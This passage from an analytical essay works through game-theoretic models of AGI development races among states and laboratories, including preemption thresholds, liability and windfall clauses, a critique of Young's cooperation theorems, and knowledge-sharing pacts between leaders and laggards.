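This is a coordination game. A should wait if it thinks B is at least 32 per cent likely to wait. If D is 1,000 instead of 100, a 2.5 per cent chance is enough. If D is only 30, deploying alone yields 9, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In a single decision, a larger catastrophe reduces the trust a developer needs in order to wait, as it does in the RAND model.

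Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already described a game of this kind, the "safety-or-suicide race". Each side that builds loses 1. If either or both build, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose 10; otherwise, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival. A lone builder therefore expects −1 and its rival −10, while two builders expect −6 each.

The same issue affects Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons. For a nuclear first strike, he sets the payoff from waiting at about 0, because deterrence preserves the status quo. This gives a threshold of (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. With the numbers above, it is 102, the same as the survival threshold for AGI. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that nobody strikes if the nuclear power waits, but that the rival deploys if the AGI leader waits. There is a reason for this difference, since a nuclear power can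 retaliate and the loser of an AGI race perhaps cannot. But the model then assumes that deterrence fails instead of deriving it.

Tan answers that the race is already under way. He places the United States and China inside the suicide region because both are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country can invest in AGI without deploying it. A government that thought the risk was small would also accelerate, believing that V was above the survival threshold.

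An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a more political version of the argument: states will race because they consider certain defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The payoffs above include no penalty for defeat beyond the lost prize. As in the stag hunt, adding one makes mutual waiting more fragile but doesn't rule it out. If losing to a rival with safe AGI lowers a player's payoff by another 50, the trust needed rises from 32 to 49 per cent.

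A better defence of Tan's conclusion assumes that the players look ahead. Suppose V stays at 50 and D at 100, while safety research raises π by one percentage point at a time. At π = 0.68, deploying alone yields 1, so both players rush to deploy, and each expects −15.5. One step earlier, at π = 0.67, deploying alone yields −0.5, which is much better than waiting for the rush, so both rush then instead. The same reasoning applies at 0.66 and at every step back to the present, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last period. Nobody can punish the first to deploy, because deployment ends the game.

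*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that, in general, preemption starts when both players have a first-mover advantage and no equilibrium in the rest of the game would give them at least as much as leading now. Tan's result can therefore follow from the assumptions, but it requires more than the cancellation of D. The players must also expect that deployment will one day be worthwhile for whoever goes first, and that they will then race to do so. If they expect V to stay below the survival threshold permanently, both can wait forever.

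The developers can also wait if safety improves enough between one chance to deploy and the next. Suppose π = 0.5 and both know that the next chance after today will come when π reaches 0.6, which takes a little over two years at λ = 0.1. Even if both rush to deploy then, each has an expected payoff of −25.5, slightly better than the −26 from deploying alone today. A binding two-year pause may therefore work even if a promise that either side could break at any moment would fail.

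### Fear of a careless rival

So far both players have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected loss that a player thinks it prevents by deploying before a more careless rival. The preemption threshold falls to

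(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

In the example, a player that estimates its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 49 per cent has a threshold of 0. If it estimates the rival's chance at 40 per cent instead, the threshold falls to −18, so it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to keep the rival from going first. Here a larger D speeds up the race, and a warning shot could do the same.

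The formula also applies when a player thinks its rival is safer. If it puts its own chance at 40 per cent and its rival's at 50, its threshold is 27.5, and below that value it would rather let the rival lead. The problem arises when each side believes it is the safer one, since they cannot both be right. Even then, the premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. A player that deploys while its rival is willing to wait prevents nothing and still has an expected payoff of −26.

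According to Tan, this formalises the unilateralist's curse, but the two problems are different. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want what is best for everyone and each judge separately whether to take some step. As a group they take it too often, because one agent who wrongly thinks it beneficial is enough. These agents need not fear each other, whereas a player in Tan's model may correctly judge that deployment is harmful and deploy anyway because it expects worse from its rival. The curse would add to this problem if players misjudged their own safety, since those who overestimated it most would have the lowest thresholds.

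Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses a milder form of this reasoning. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. The policy now also includes commitments that apply only when the company can be confident that competitors are taking the same precautions. Such conditional commitments fit a coordination game, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to make them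 sincerely.

### Making the leader pay or share

To measure the harm from preemption, Tan considers a planner who adds up both players' payoffs and deploys only if the sum is positive. The planner's threshold is

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

or 202 in the example. At V = 150, a lone developer that fully counted its own risk would still deploy, because it would gain 24, although the other player would lose 50. Even this benchmark is too low if a catastrophe also harms people outside the game, whom the planner leaves out.

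One remedy is a liability that falls on the leader alone. If the leader must pay an extra amount D′ when its AGI proves unsafe, this cost does not cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)D′) / ((1 − 2S)π).

When S = 0, a liability of 2D raises the developer's threshold to the planner's. In the example, a liability of 200 raises it from 2 to 202.

Even with liability, the leader is still willing to deploy at a loss. At V = 202, the leader expects 101 − 150 − 1 = −50, the same as the follower. The survival threshold has risen along with the preemption threshold, so the distance between them is still 100. But the players' losses now include money that somebody else receives, and society as a whole breaks even.

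Nobody can collect damages after everyone is dead, so Tan proposes that developers hand over collateral before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. This doesn't quite match his formula, which charges the leader only when AGI proves unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, collateral of 2(1 − π)D is enough, or 100 in the example. But if the developer counts the loss only in the half of cases in which it survives, the required collateral goes back up to 200.

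Liability can therefore work only if the developer commits the money in advance, and only if some authority can control that developer. This may be possible with a private laboratory, but a state would first have to agree to put its money out of its own reach. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral on the scale of global ruin, and that a leader might accept losing it in exchange for dominance. He thinks the mechanism works best against disasters that people survive. Smaller sums still have some effect, and under his formula a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22.

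The alternative is to make second place more attractive by raising S. The share needed to bring the preemption threshold up to the planner's is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 49.5 per cent in the example. At that share, the survival threshold is also 202, so sharing closes the suicide region, which liability only moves. But the split has to be nearly equal. Giving the follower 25 per cent raises the preemption threshold from 2 to just 4, and giving it 40 per cent raises it to 10.

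Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. The usual proposal sends the money to good causes rather than to the rival. If both players value those causes equally, the donation cancels out, and the threshold is I/((1 − τ)π), where τ is the share the leader gives away. Donating half the prize then raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, while giving half to the rival would remove the incentive to preempt altogether. To raise the threshold to 202, the leader would have to donate about 99 per cent.

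The windfall clause does better in a model where developers choose how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The leader avoids disaster with probability Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with disaster. If Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, this probability is 40 per cent. Suppose the firms value money they donate at 70 per cent of money they keep. A pledge of 68 per cent of the prize then gives the leader less to lose by coming second, so it becomes fully safe and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

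In this model, firms are more willing to join a windfall clause when the competition is more dangerous, because they gain more from the added safety. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up an advantage alone. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw during the race once they learn who is ahead, but this does not show that the winner would pay. A developer has already handed over collateral when it deploys, whereas a windfall payment is due afterwards, when the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to collect it.

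## A repeated game with many unequal developers, written out and tested

Most of the models described so far have two players, often identical ones. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models any number of states and laboratories that differ in computing power, skill and risk tolerance. Young argues that the fight to control AGI may endanger humanity more than AGI itself, just as passengers fighting over a steering wheel can crash a car before it gets anywhere. Young also offers a proof that cooperation can last under certain conditions. The paper's equations do not support the proof, but the reasons it fails show what a better model would need.

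### The equations

Developer i has compute cᵢ, expertise eᵢ between 0 and 1, and risk tolerance ρᵢ between 0 and 1. Compute follows a lognormal distribution, so a few developers have far more than the rest. In each period, a developer chooses whether to cooperate or defect (aᵢ), what fraction rᵢ of its compute to spend on AGI research, and whether to share its information (sᵢ = 1) or keep it secret (sᵢ = 0).

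Its capability T then grows according to

Tᵢ(t+1) = Tᵢ(t) + α rᵢ cᵢ eᵢ (1 + γsᵢ).

Here α converts effort into capability, and γ is a bonus for developers that share. Shared knowledge K is a common pool, which grows with the capability of everyone who shares:

K(t+1) = K(t) + β Σ sᵢTᵢ(t).

Audits are random. A developer's verification status Vᵢ is 1 if an audit selects it and clears it, and 0 otherwise. Collective security S stands for the group's power to check its members and punish them, and it equals the total capability of the developers that have just passed:

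S(t) = Σ VᵢTᵢ(t).

The paper also prints a version of this equation that uses the previous period's audits and capabilities. Each developer's payoff per period is

Uᵢ = λTᵢ + μK + φsᵢK + σS − ξ Σ Tⱼ − ηrᵢ² − θ(1 − Vᵢ),

where the sum covers its rivals j. The first three terms are economic: income from the developer's own capability, income from the common pool, and an extra return on the pool for those who share. The next two concern security, with a benefit from collective enforcement and a loss from rivals' capability. The last two are the cost of research and a charge θ on any developer without a passed audit, including those that no auditor visited. Developers maximise the discounted sum of these payoffs. New ones join at random, on average one every 20 periods.

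### Two developers over three periods

Suppose developer A has compute 10 and expertise 0.9, and developer B has compute 4 and expertise 0.6. Young gives few numerical values, so let α = 0.1, γ = 0.25, β = 0.5, λ = μ = 1, φ = σ = 0.1, ξ = 0.2, η = θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Both start with a capability of 1, put all their compute into research and always share. B passes an audit in period 1, A passes one in period 2, and neither passes in period 3.

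| Period | A's capability | B's capability | Shared knowledge | Collective security | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.60 | 2.71 | 3.25 | 5.74 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 1.90 | 5.14 | 0.00 | 8.65 | 5.68 |

In period 2, A earns 3.25 from its own capability, 2.71 from the pool, 0.27 as a sharer and 0.33 from collective security. It loses 0.32 to B's capability and 0.50 to research costs, which leaves 5.74. Young describes collective security as something that grows with contributions, but the equation recalculates it from zero each period. Collective security falls to zero in period 3 because no audit succeeded.

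### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every developer always cooperates and shares, provided that

1. β > γ + ξ/μ,
2. θ ≤ μβ/δ,
3. ξ ≥ λα/δ.

Young takes these conditions to mean that network effects dominate, verification is affordable and punishments are credible. The example meets all three, since 0.5 exceeds 0.45, 0.5 is below 0.56 and 0.2 exceeds 0.11. The proof sketch uses the folk theorem and the trigger-strategy condition, where μβ is the payoff from cooperating, λα is the payoff from defecting and ξ is the payoff under punishment.

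Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on the probability that a developer defects:

1 / (1 + pξτ).

Here p is the frequency of audits, τ is the time until the next agreed milestone, and ξ is now the severity of sanctions. With four audits a year, two years to the milestone and ξ = 0.2, the ceiling is 38 per cent.

Young supports Theorem 2 with an intuition instead of a proof, and the theorem cannot hold in general. Multiplying every payoff by 100, like counting in cents instead of dollars, changes nobody's decisions, but it makes ξ equal 20 and lowers the ceiling to 0.6 per cent. The formula also leaves out how much a defector stands to gain.

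### Sharing without sacrifice

Neither the choice to defect nor risk tolerance appears in any of the equations above, so a developer that defects gets the same capability, audit results and payoff as one that cooperates. Young assumes that an audit catches a defector 80 per cent of the time, but in the equation for V a defector passes as often as any other developer.

Every effect of sharing favours the laboratory that shares. Sharing speeds up its own research, enlarges a pool from which it draws income, and earns the extra return φK. It does not speed up rivals, because neither K nor anyone else's sharing enters their capability equations. If B kept everything secret from the start, its payoff in period 2 would fall from 3.26 to 1.72. Young's discussion describes a laboratory that defects and gains a temporary spike in capability, but in the equation secrecy slows a laboratory down.

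The conclusion of Theorem 1 therefore holds for a reason unrelated to its proof. Each developer does best by sharing, no matter what the others do, so universal sharing is an equilibrium without threats, audits or patience, even when the three conditions fail.

The developers also race in this equilibrium. With the numbers above, one more unit of capability raises its owner's discounted payoff over all later periods by about 54. Full-speed research adds 0.3 units a period for B, worth about 16, and subtracts 0.5 from its payoff, so both developers research at full speed. Each also wants the other to do so, because an extra unit of A's capability lowers B's payoff by 1.8 through the rivalry term and raises it by about 45 through the pool. Whenever condition 1 holds and δ is at least one half, a developer gains from a faster rival that shares. Theorem 1 does not specify how much compute the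 developers put into research, which determines how fast they go.

In other models of research, researchers can gain from secrecy. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) studies researchers who must solve a series of steps, where the first to publish each solution collects its reward. A researcher who keeps a solution secret can start on the next step while the others are still working on the previous one. Suppose there are two equally able researchers and two steps, and the second step takes twice as long on average. If the rewards are 30 for the first step and 70 for the second, each researcher expects 50 when both share at once, and a researcher who withholds while the other shares expects 46. If the rewards are 10 and 90, withholding raises that researcher's expected reward to 54, and both researchers withhold.

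For researchers of unequal ability, immediate sharing is an equilibrium if each step's reward, adjusted for difficulty, is at least a certain fraction of any later step's. That fraction is the strongest researcher's share of the group's total ability. If ability is compute times expertise, A has 79 per cent of the total, so the reward for an early step would have to be at least 79 per cent of the reward for an equally hard later one. A race in which most of the reward comes with AGI itself would fall far short of that threshold.

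*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can publish a verified warning. The warning helps others to protect themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. Suppose 60 per cent of the laboratories with such findings are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. Publishing a warning adds 6 to the sender's payoff, while a faster rival reduces that payoff by 8 if the sender is advanced and by 2 if it is less advanced. Preparing the warning also reduces the payoff, by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30.

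In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 30 per cent of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 12 per cent of their findings, and the others publish 18 per cent. A subsidy that doubled the value of a warning to its sender would double the number of warnings, but also the chance that each one makes the rival speed up.

### Conditions that rule out a dilemma

The conditions of Theorem 1 cause a separate problem. Condition 1 implies that μβ is greater than ξ. Condition 3 implies that ξ is greater than λα, because δ is less than 1. Together they give

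μβ > ξ > λα.

In the proof's terms, cooperating and being punished both give a higher payoff per period than defecting. As long as the conditions hold, no developer would be tempted to defect, whatever numbers are chosen.

The formula for the discount factor then breaks down. In the example it requires

δ ≥ (0.1 − 0.5) / (0.1 − 0.2) = 4,

which is impossible for a number below 1. The formula comes from dividing an inequality by the difference between the payoffs from defection and punishment. That difference is negative here, so the inequality should change direction. The correct requirement is that δ be at most 4, which is always true.

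Part of the problem is that Young describes ξ as a security loss but enters it as a positive payoff. Replacing 0.2 with −0.2 makes the formula usable again, and it then requires δ to be at least −1.3. Every developer meets that requirement, because cooperation still yields 0.5 and defection 0.1.

The conditions are also hard to interpret individually. In condition 1, a larger γ makes cooperation harder, although γ is the reward for sharing. The proof does not use condition 2, which implies that more patient developers can afford less verification. None of the conditions includes compute or expertise. Without sharing, A gains 0.9 units of capability a period and B gains 0.24, yet the proof gives both the same payoff from defecting. The inequality among developers, the model's main attraction, therefore does not affect its principal result.

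### Faulty audits in a game that keeps growing

The proof also uses a theorem for a different kind of game. Fudenberg and Maskin assumed that players can observe past actions, but Young's auditors visit only some developers and miss a fifth of the defectors they do visit. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) covers imperfect observation. It shows that patient players can still sustain cooperation if the public evidence can distinguish one player's deviation from another's. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies this theorem to agreements to share security information.

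In Young's model, developers base their strategies on the history of K and S. With only two developers, each can subtract its own contribution from the growth of K to see whether the other shared. With three equally capable developers, K falls short by the same amount whichever one kept its results secret, so the other two cannot tell from K whom to punish.

The game also changes from period to period. In the table, the same actions earn A −0.20 in period 0 and 8.65 in period 3. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's folk theorem for games with changing states does not apply either, because it requires a finite set of states that can recur, whereas capability and shared knowledge in Young's model never fall and have no upper limit. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of players, but new developers arrive during the game.

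The threat that the proof relies on is not credible either. The obvious way to punish another developer is to stop sharing, but this lowers the punisher's own payoff. The trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because mutual racing is an equilibrium of that game. The closest equivalent in Young's model is the equilibrium in which everybody shares, and switching to it would not punish anyone.

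Finally, the model doesn't include catastrophe, although Young's paper is about competition that ends in disaster through neglected safety, preemptive strikes or war. A rival's progress reduces a developer's payoff by a fixed amount per unit, and the game never ends, so the model cannot show whether cooperation makes anyone safer.

### Whether safety gains value as others join

Young's central idea is that safety has network effects, meaning that investment in it becomes more valuable as more developers take part. The equations include this only weakly. When B shares, the ordinary return on the pool, μK, rises by the same amount whether or not A shares. Only the bonus φsᵢK makes sharing worth more to B if A has been sharing. In period 2 it is worth 0.27 to B if A has been sharing and 0.12 if A has not. But condition 1, the one about network effects, does not include φ and can hold even when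 φ is zero. The equations also don't make shared knowledge reduce any danger.

*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives the idea better support. It studies risks that depend on other people's precautions as well as one's own. Its main example is airline security, where a careful airline may still load an unchecked bag from a careless one. Similar reasoning applies to a catastrophe that any developer could cause. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one, each developer would lose 100 if it happened, and safety measures remove a developer's own risk. If all the others are safe, these measures are worth 20 to a developer. If one other developer is careless, they are worth only 16, because in a fifth of cases the catastrophe happens anyway. If nine others are careless, they are worth less than 3.

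Suppose there are three developers and safety costs each of them 14. If the other two are careless, safety is worth only 12.8 to each developer, so nobody invests. If one developer is persuaded to invest, safety becomes worth 16 to each of the others, so they invest too. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. A regulator or a treaty might need to secure only a few participants, and the rest would join in their own interest.

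Knowledge has the opposite effect in their analysis. When one firm's research benefits everybody, the others have less reason to do their own, and tipping cannot occur. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research probably has this problem, because the developer that produces it bears the initial cost while the results spread to competitors. Young's K is a pool of knowledge, so it fits this case, in which others' contributions tempt a developer to contribute less. The network effect is more plausible for precautions such as testing a system before release or securing it against theft, which guard against a shared accident.

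### A minimal repair

Young's list of features is still useful because few models combine unequal resources, shared knowledge, audits, sanctions and new entrants. Three changes would turn it into a model of a real dilemma.

The first is to let rivals learn from what a developer shares. The capability equation becomes

Tᵢ(t+1) = Tᵢ(t) + α rᵢ cᵢ eᵢ + κ Σ sⱼTⱼ(t),

where κ is the fraction of a sharer's capability that each rival can absorb in a period. Let κ = 0.5, λ = 1, ξ = 0.6 and μβ = 0.1, and leave out φ. Consider two developers with a capability of 1 and count only the direct effects on later payoffs. Sharing strengthens the rival, which costs the sharer 0.3, and returns 0.1 through the pool. The rival gains 0.6. Each developer then gets 0.4 if both share and nothing if neither does. A developer that receives without sharing gets 0.6, and one that shares without receiving loses 0.2. This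 is a prisoner's dilemma. If capabilities stood still, a trigger strategy would sustain sharing as long as δ was at least (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or one third.

Inequality now matters too, because a leader gives away more than it receives. With these numbers, it prefers no sharing once it is more than three times as capable as its rival. If A and B worked separately at full speed, A would pass that point after 12 periods.

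The second change adds a hazard rate of catastrophe, which rises with the speed of development and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The third makes risk tolerance affect behavior by having developer i act as if the hazard were (1 − ρᵢ) times its true size.

For example, suppose an agreement is worth 1 per period to each of two developers and δ is 0.9. A defector gets 5 at once, and both get 0.8 per period after that. Each developer that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in every period. Keeping the agreement is worth 10. Defecting is worth 7.3 to a developer that takes full account of the risk and 12.2 to one that ignores it. The agreement fails if either developer's ρ is above about 0.77.

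A new theorem would have to show that punishing a defector is in the punisher's interest at every combination of capabilities, including those where the defector is far ahead. It would have to include the choice of research speed and require audits whose results depend on conduct and reveal who defected. It would also have to cover the end of the race, when a developer about to reach AGI may no longer fear later punishment. Fudenberg and Koh solve their model directly for Markov perfect equilibria instead of applying a folk theorem.

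Such a theorem may also need conditions that change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries whose compute keeps growing. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen systems, but after two years it would need less than 6. The leader has less and less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and secret progress less tempting.

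### Pre-registration, shared weights and automatic sanctions

Young proposes a consortium to put cooperation into practice. Core members would need at least 20 per cent of the compute of the leading laboratories and at least 80 per cent of the best performance on standard benchmarks. Developers that met only one threshold would become associates with delayed access and limited votes, and others could join as observers. Young presents the structure and figures as one speculative possibility.

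Before a major training run, members would register its design and planned compute in a cryptographic form that they could not alter, so that they could later prove they had kept to the plan without revealing trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could re-run short segments of a declared training run and compare the results, and estimates that the method is one to five years away. A stricter version would prevent a run from starting until every party had signed it cryptographically, but nobody has built a prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

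Registration also misses work that nobody declares. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists registration among 28 ways to check limits on research, along with resident auditors like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Young acknowledges a similar gap, since a laboratory could secretly train a small model and scale it up later.

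Sanctions would follow automatically within 72 hours of verified non-compliance, with warnings for minor breaches and exclusion for serious ones. This would prevent political delay after a breach was verified, but it would not speed up verification. A regulator could enforce part of the penalty through chips that slow down or stop unless it periodically renews their licence.

The central mechanism is a pool of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Core members would regularly contribute their weights and training checkpoints and have immediate access to everyone else's. Young expects the growing pool to make membership more attractive than working alone. But a member that leaves or is excluded loses only future contributions and can keep what it has already copied. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for cooperation, 5 for defection and 1 under punishment, cooperation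 required a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose the pool raises the payoff from cooperating to 4, while copied weights raise a defector's immediate payoff to 7 and its later payoffs to 2. The required discount factor then rises to 0.6, which makes cooperation harder to sustain despite its higher payoff.

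## How differences in compute, skill and risk tolerance change the race

Differences in compute and skill do not affect Young's main theorem. In most race models, however, they matter a great deal because they put one developer ahead, and a lead changes what both sides gain by continuing to race.

### When a laggard gives up

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. Each step forward is equally likely to go to either developer, and competing for it costs each 10. The leader needs only one more step. If the follower also needs one, staying in the race is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. If it needs two, it has an even chance of getting to where it needs only one, so staying is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If it needs three, staying is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so it gives up, even though it would have a one in eight chance of winning if it stayed.

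In the 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, even a follower with almost as good a chance of winning as the leader drops out if it cannot overtake the leader during the race.

The example also suggests why Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower. A step forward brings the leader closer to the prize and may also persuade the follower to quit, sparing the leader further competition. Efforts rise as the gap narrows because more depends on each step. The next step decides the race when both developers need only one, but when the follower needs three, winning the next step only raises its chance of winning the race from 12.5 to 25 per cent. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory experiment with human players (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 2025), average effort was likewise highest when the players were tied.

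A strong enough motive to win can make up for being behind. In the 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, the winner depends partly on how much each player values the prize and how heavily it discounts the future. If the prize in the example is worth 200 to the follower, staying in the race is worth 7.5 to it even when it needs three steps to win. A state that fears defeat may therefore keep racing when a laboratory with the same compute would stop.

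### When a laggard gambles

In these models, a laggard can only compete or quit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), also lets it cut corners on safety. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a dangerous technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of rising one level each period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More advanced versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is riskier than one it understands well. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and wins without risk.

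The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster costs both states 1. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between them. Let w be the chance that deploying the basic version ends the race, in victory or disaster, and d the chance of disaster alone. For a laggard that will otherwise lose, victory is an improvement of e, while disaster makes things worse by 1 − e. Deploying pays if e(w − d) > (1 − e)d, which simplifies to

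ew > d.

Suppose w is 14 per cent and d is 11 per cent for a state at level 1. The laggard waits if e = 0.5 but gambles if e = 0.9, even though gambling is almost four times as likely to end in disaster as in victory.

If the laggard catches up to level 2, the same basic version might carry a risk of only 1 per cent. Each state would now win half the time anyway, so it has less to gain from deploying, and the condition for deploying becomes ew > 2d. Both states deploy the basic version if e is above about 0.14. At e = 0.5, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a laggard that was waiting starts to deploy. But at e = 0.9 it makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer takes an 11 per cent risk. A rival is most dangerous when it is far enough behind to take a large risk but still has a real chance of winning.

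In this model, safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example, with e = 0.3, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead if the most advanced version available to each has a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If that risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy that version at every stage. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent in this example therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements reduce the overall chance again. Reducing enmity never increases the overall chance of disaster.

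These are best-case results because Stafford and colleagues examine the equilibrium with the lowest risk when several exist. States that fail to coordinate on it would do worse.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader might be able to persuade a laggard not to race by offering to share knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, another working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing what they call transformative AI, which corresponds to AGI here, and the leader shares its less advanced discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

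In each period, two states each decide whether to spend 1 on research. Research yields a discovery with probability ν and a failure with probability φ, and every failure reduces both states' payoffs by λ. A discovery is worth α per period forever. A state keeps all of this if it alone has the discovery, and the two split it equally if both do. Each discovery at the frontier has probability θ of being AGI, which gives the winner τ per period and reduces the loser's payoff by κ per period. Knowledge from the leader carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

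Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the other developer an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final discovery, which brings AGI. Both sides follow a trigger strategy, so if either breaks the pact, both start racing.

In one example, the pact holds at only one gap. The discount factor is 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, and each state that does research causes expected failure costs of 0.25 per period.

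| Discoveries by which the leader is ahead | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks the pact | keeps the pact | race |
| 2 | keeps the pact | keeps the pact | no race |
| 3 or more | keeps the pact | breaks the pact | race |

A leader that withholds a discovery it owes under the pact gains an extra 0.45 per period, which is worth 8.55 today. If it is so far ahead that it can't lose the race that follows, it loses only about 6.4 by racing, so it breaks the pact. Of that loss, 2.7 comes from the laggard's failures and 3.7 from losing the right to keep the final discovery to itself. When the laggard is closer, the leader also risks losing AGI. Winning is worth 95 more than losing, so even a small chance of defeat is enough to make the leader keep the pact.

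The pact saves the laggard 1 in research costs and 0.25 in failures every period. A laggard with no hope of winning gains about 10 more from the pact than from racing, after we subtract its share of the final discovery. A laggard only one discovery behind has a chance at AGI worth more than this.

Higher stakes can therefore help. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never shares because it has less to fear from a race. The outcome also depends on α, the value of ordinary discoveries. With the example's other numbers unchanged, a distant laggard gives up on its own if α is below about 0.33, because research is no longer worth doing. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader shares even with a laggard that has no hope of winning, only to prevent its failures. Above 0.5, the pact can work only at intermediate gaps, and if α is too high, it can't work at any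 gap.

The leader can sometimes keep the laggard from racing by sharing knowledge when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays in money, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing first, so the deal may collapse at the outset. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In other cases, only payments work. Some pacts survive even if the leader can't see what the laggard is doing, because secret research still costs money and a failure would reveal it.

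Stafford and Trager compare the pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. They added promises of civilian assistance after objections from other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade. Some studies have since found that civilian assistance makes weapons programmes more likely, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes such programmes less likely. Assistance would be a worse problem for an AGI pact if the knowledge that makes AI useful also leads to AGI.

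### Whether a lead lasts

The pact keeps the gap constant, and without it both states make discoveries at the same average rate. If being ahead makes further progress easier, however, a gap of two can soon become a gap of three. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, studies when this happens. The model tracks a leader's advantage over a follower in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z) and in hardware (h). All are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold advantage. Writing x′ for the rate at which x changes,

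x′ = φ + ax + β × min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + ρx + bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + μy + ch.

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent a temporary head start. The signs of a, b and c determine whether each gap shrinks on its own (negative) or reinforces itself (positive). Using AI helps improve it (β), better AI spreads faster (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware slows the spread of AI (τ).

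The income gap is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z),

where k is the gap in capital per worker and α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. If hardware limits the use of AI, h takes the place of z. Investment can respond to higher productivity at once or only gradually, which gives four cases. The conditions below apply after the head start has faded.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits the use of AI |
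|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | The lead grows if a + b > 0 or βρ > ab | The lead grows if a + c + μ > 0 or βμ > a(c + μ) |
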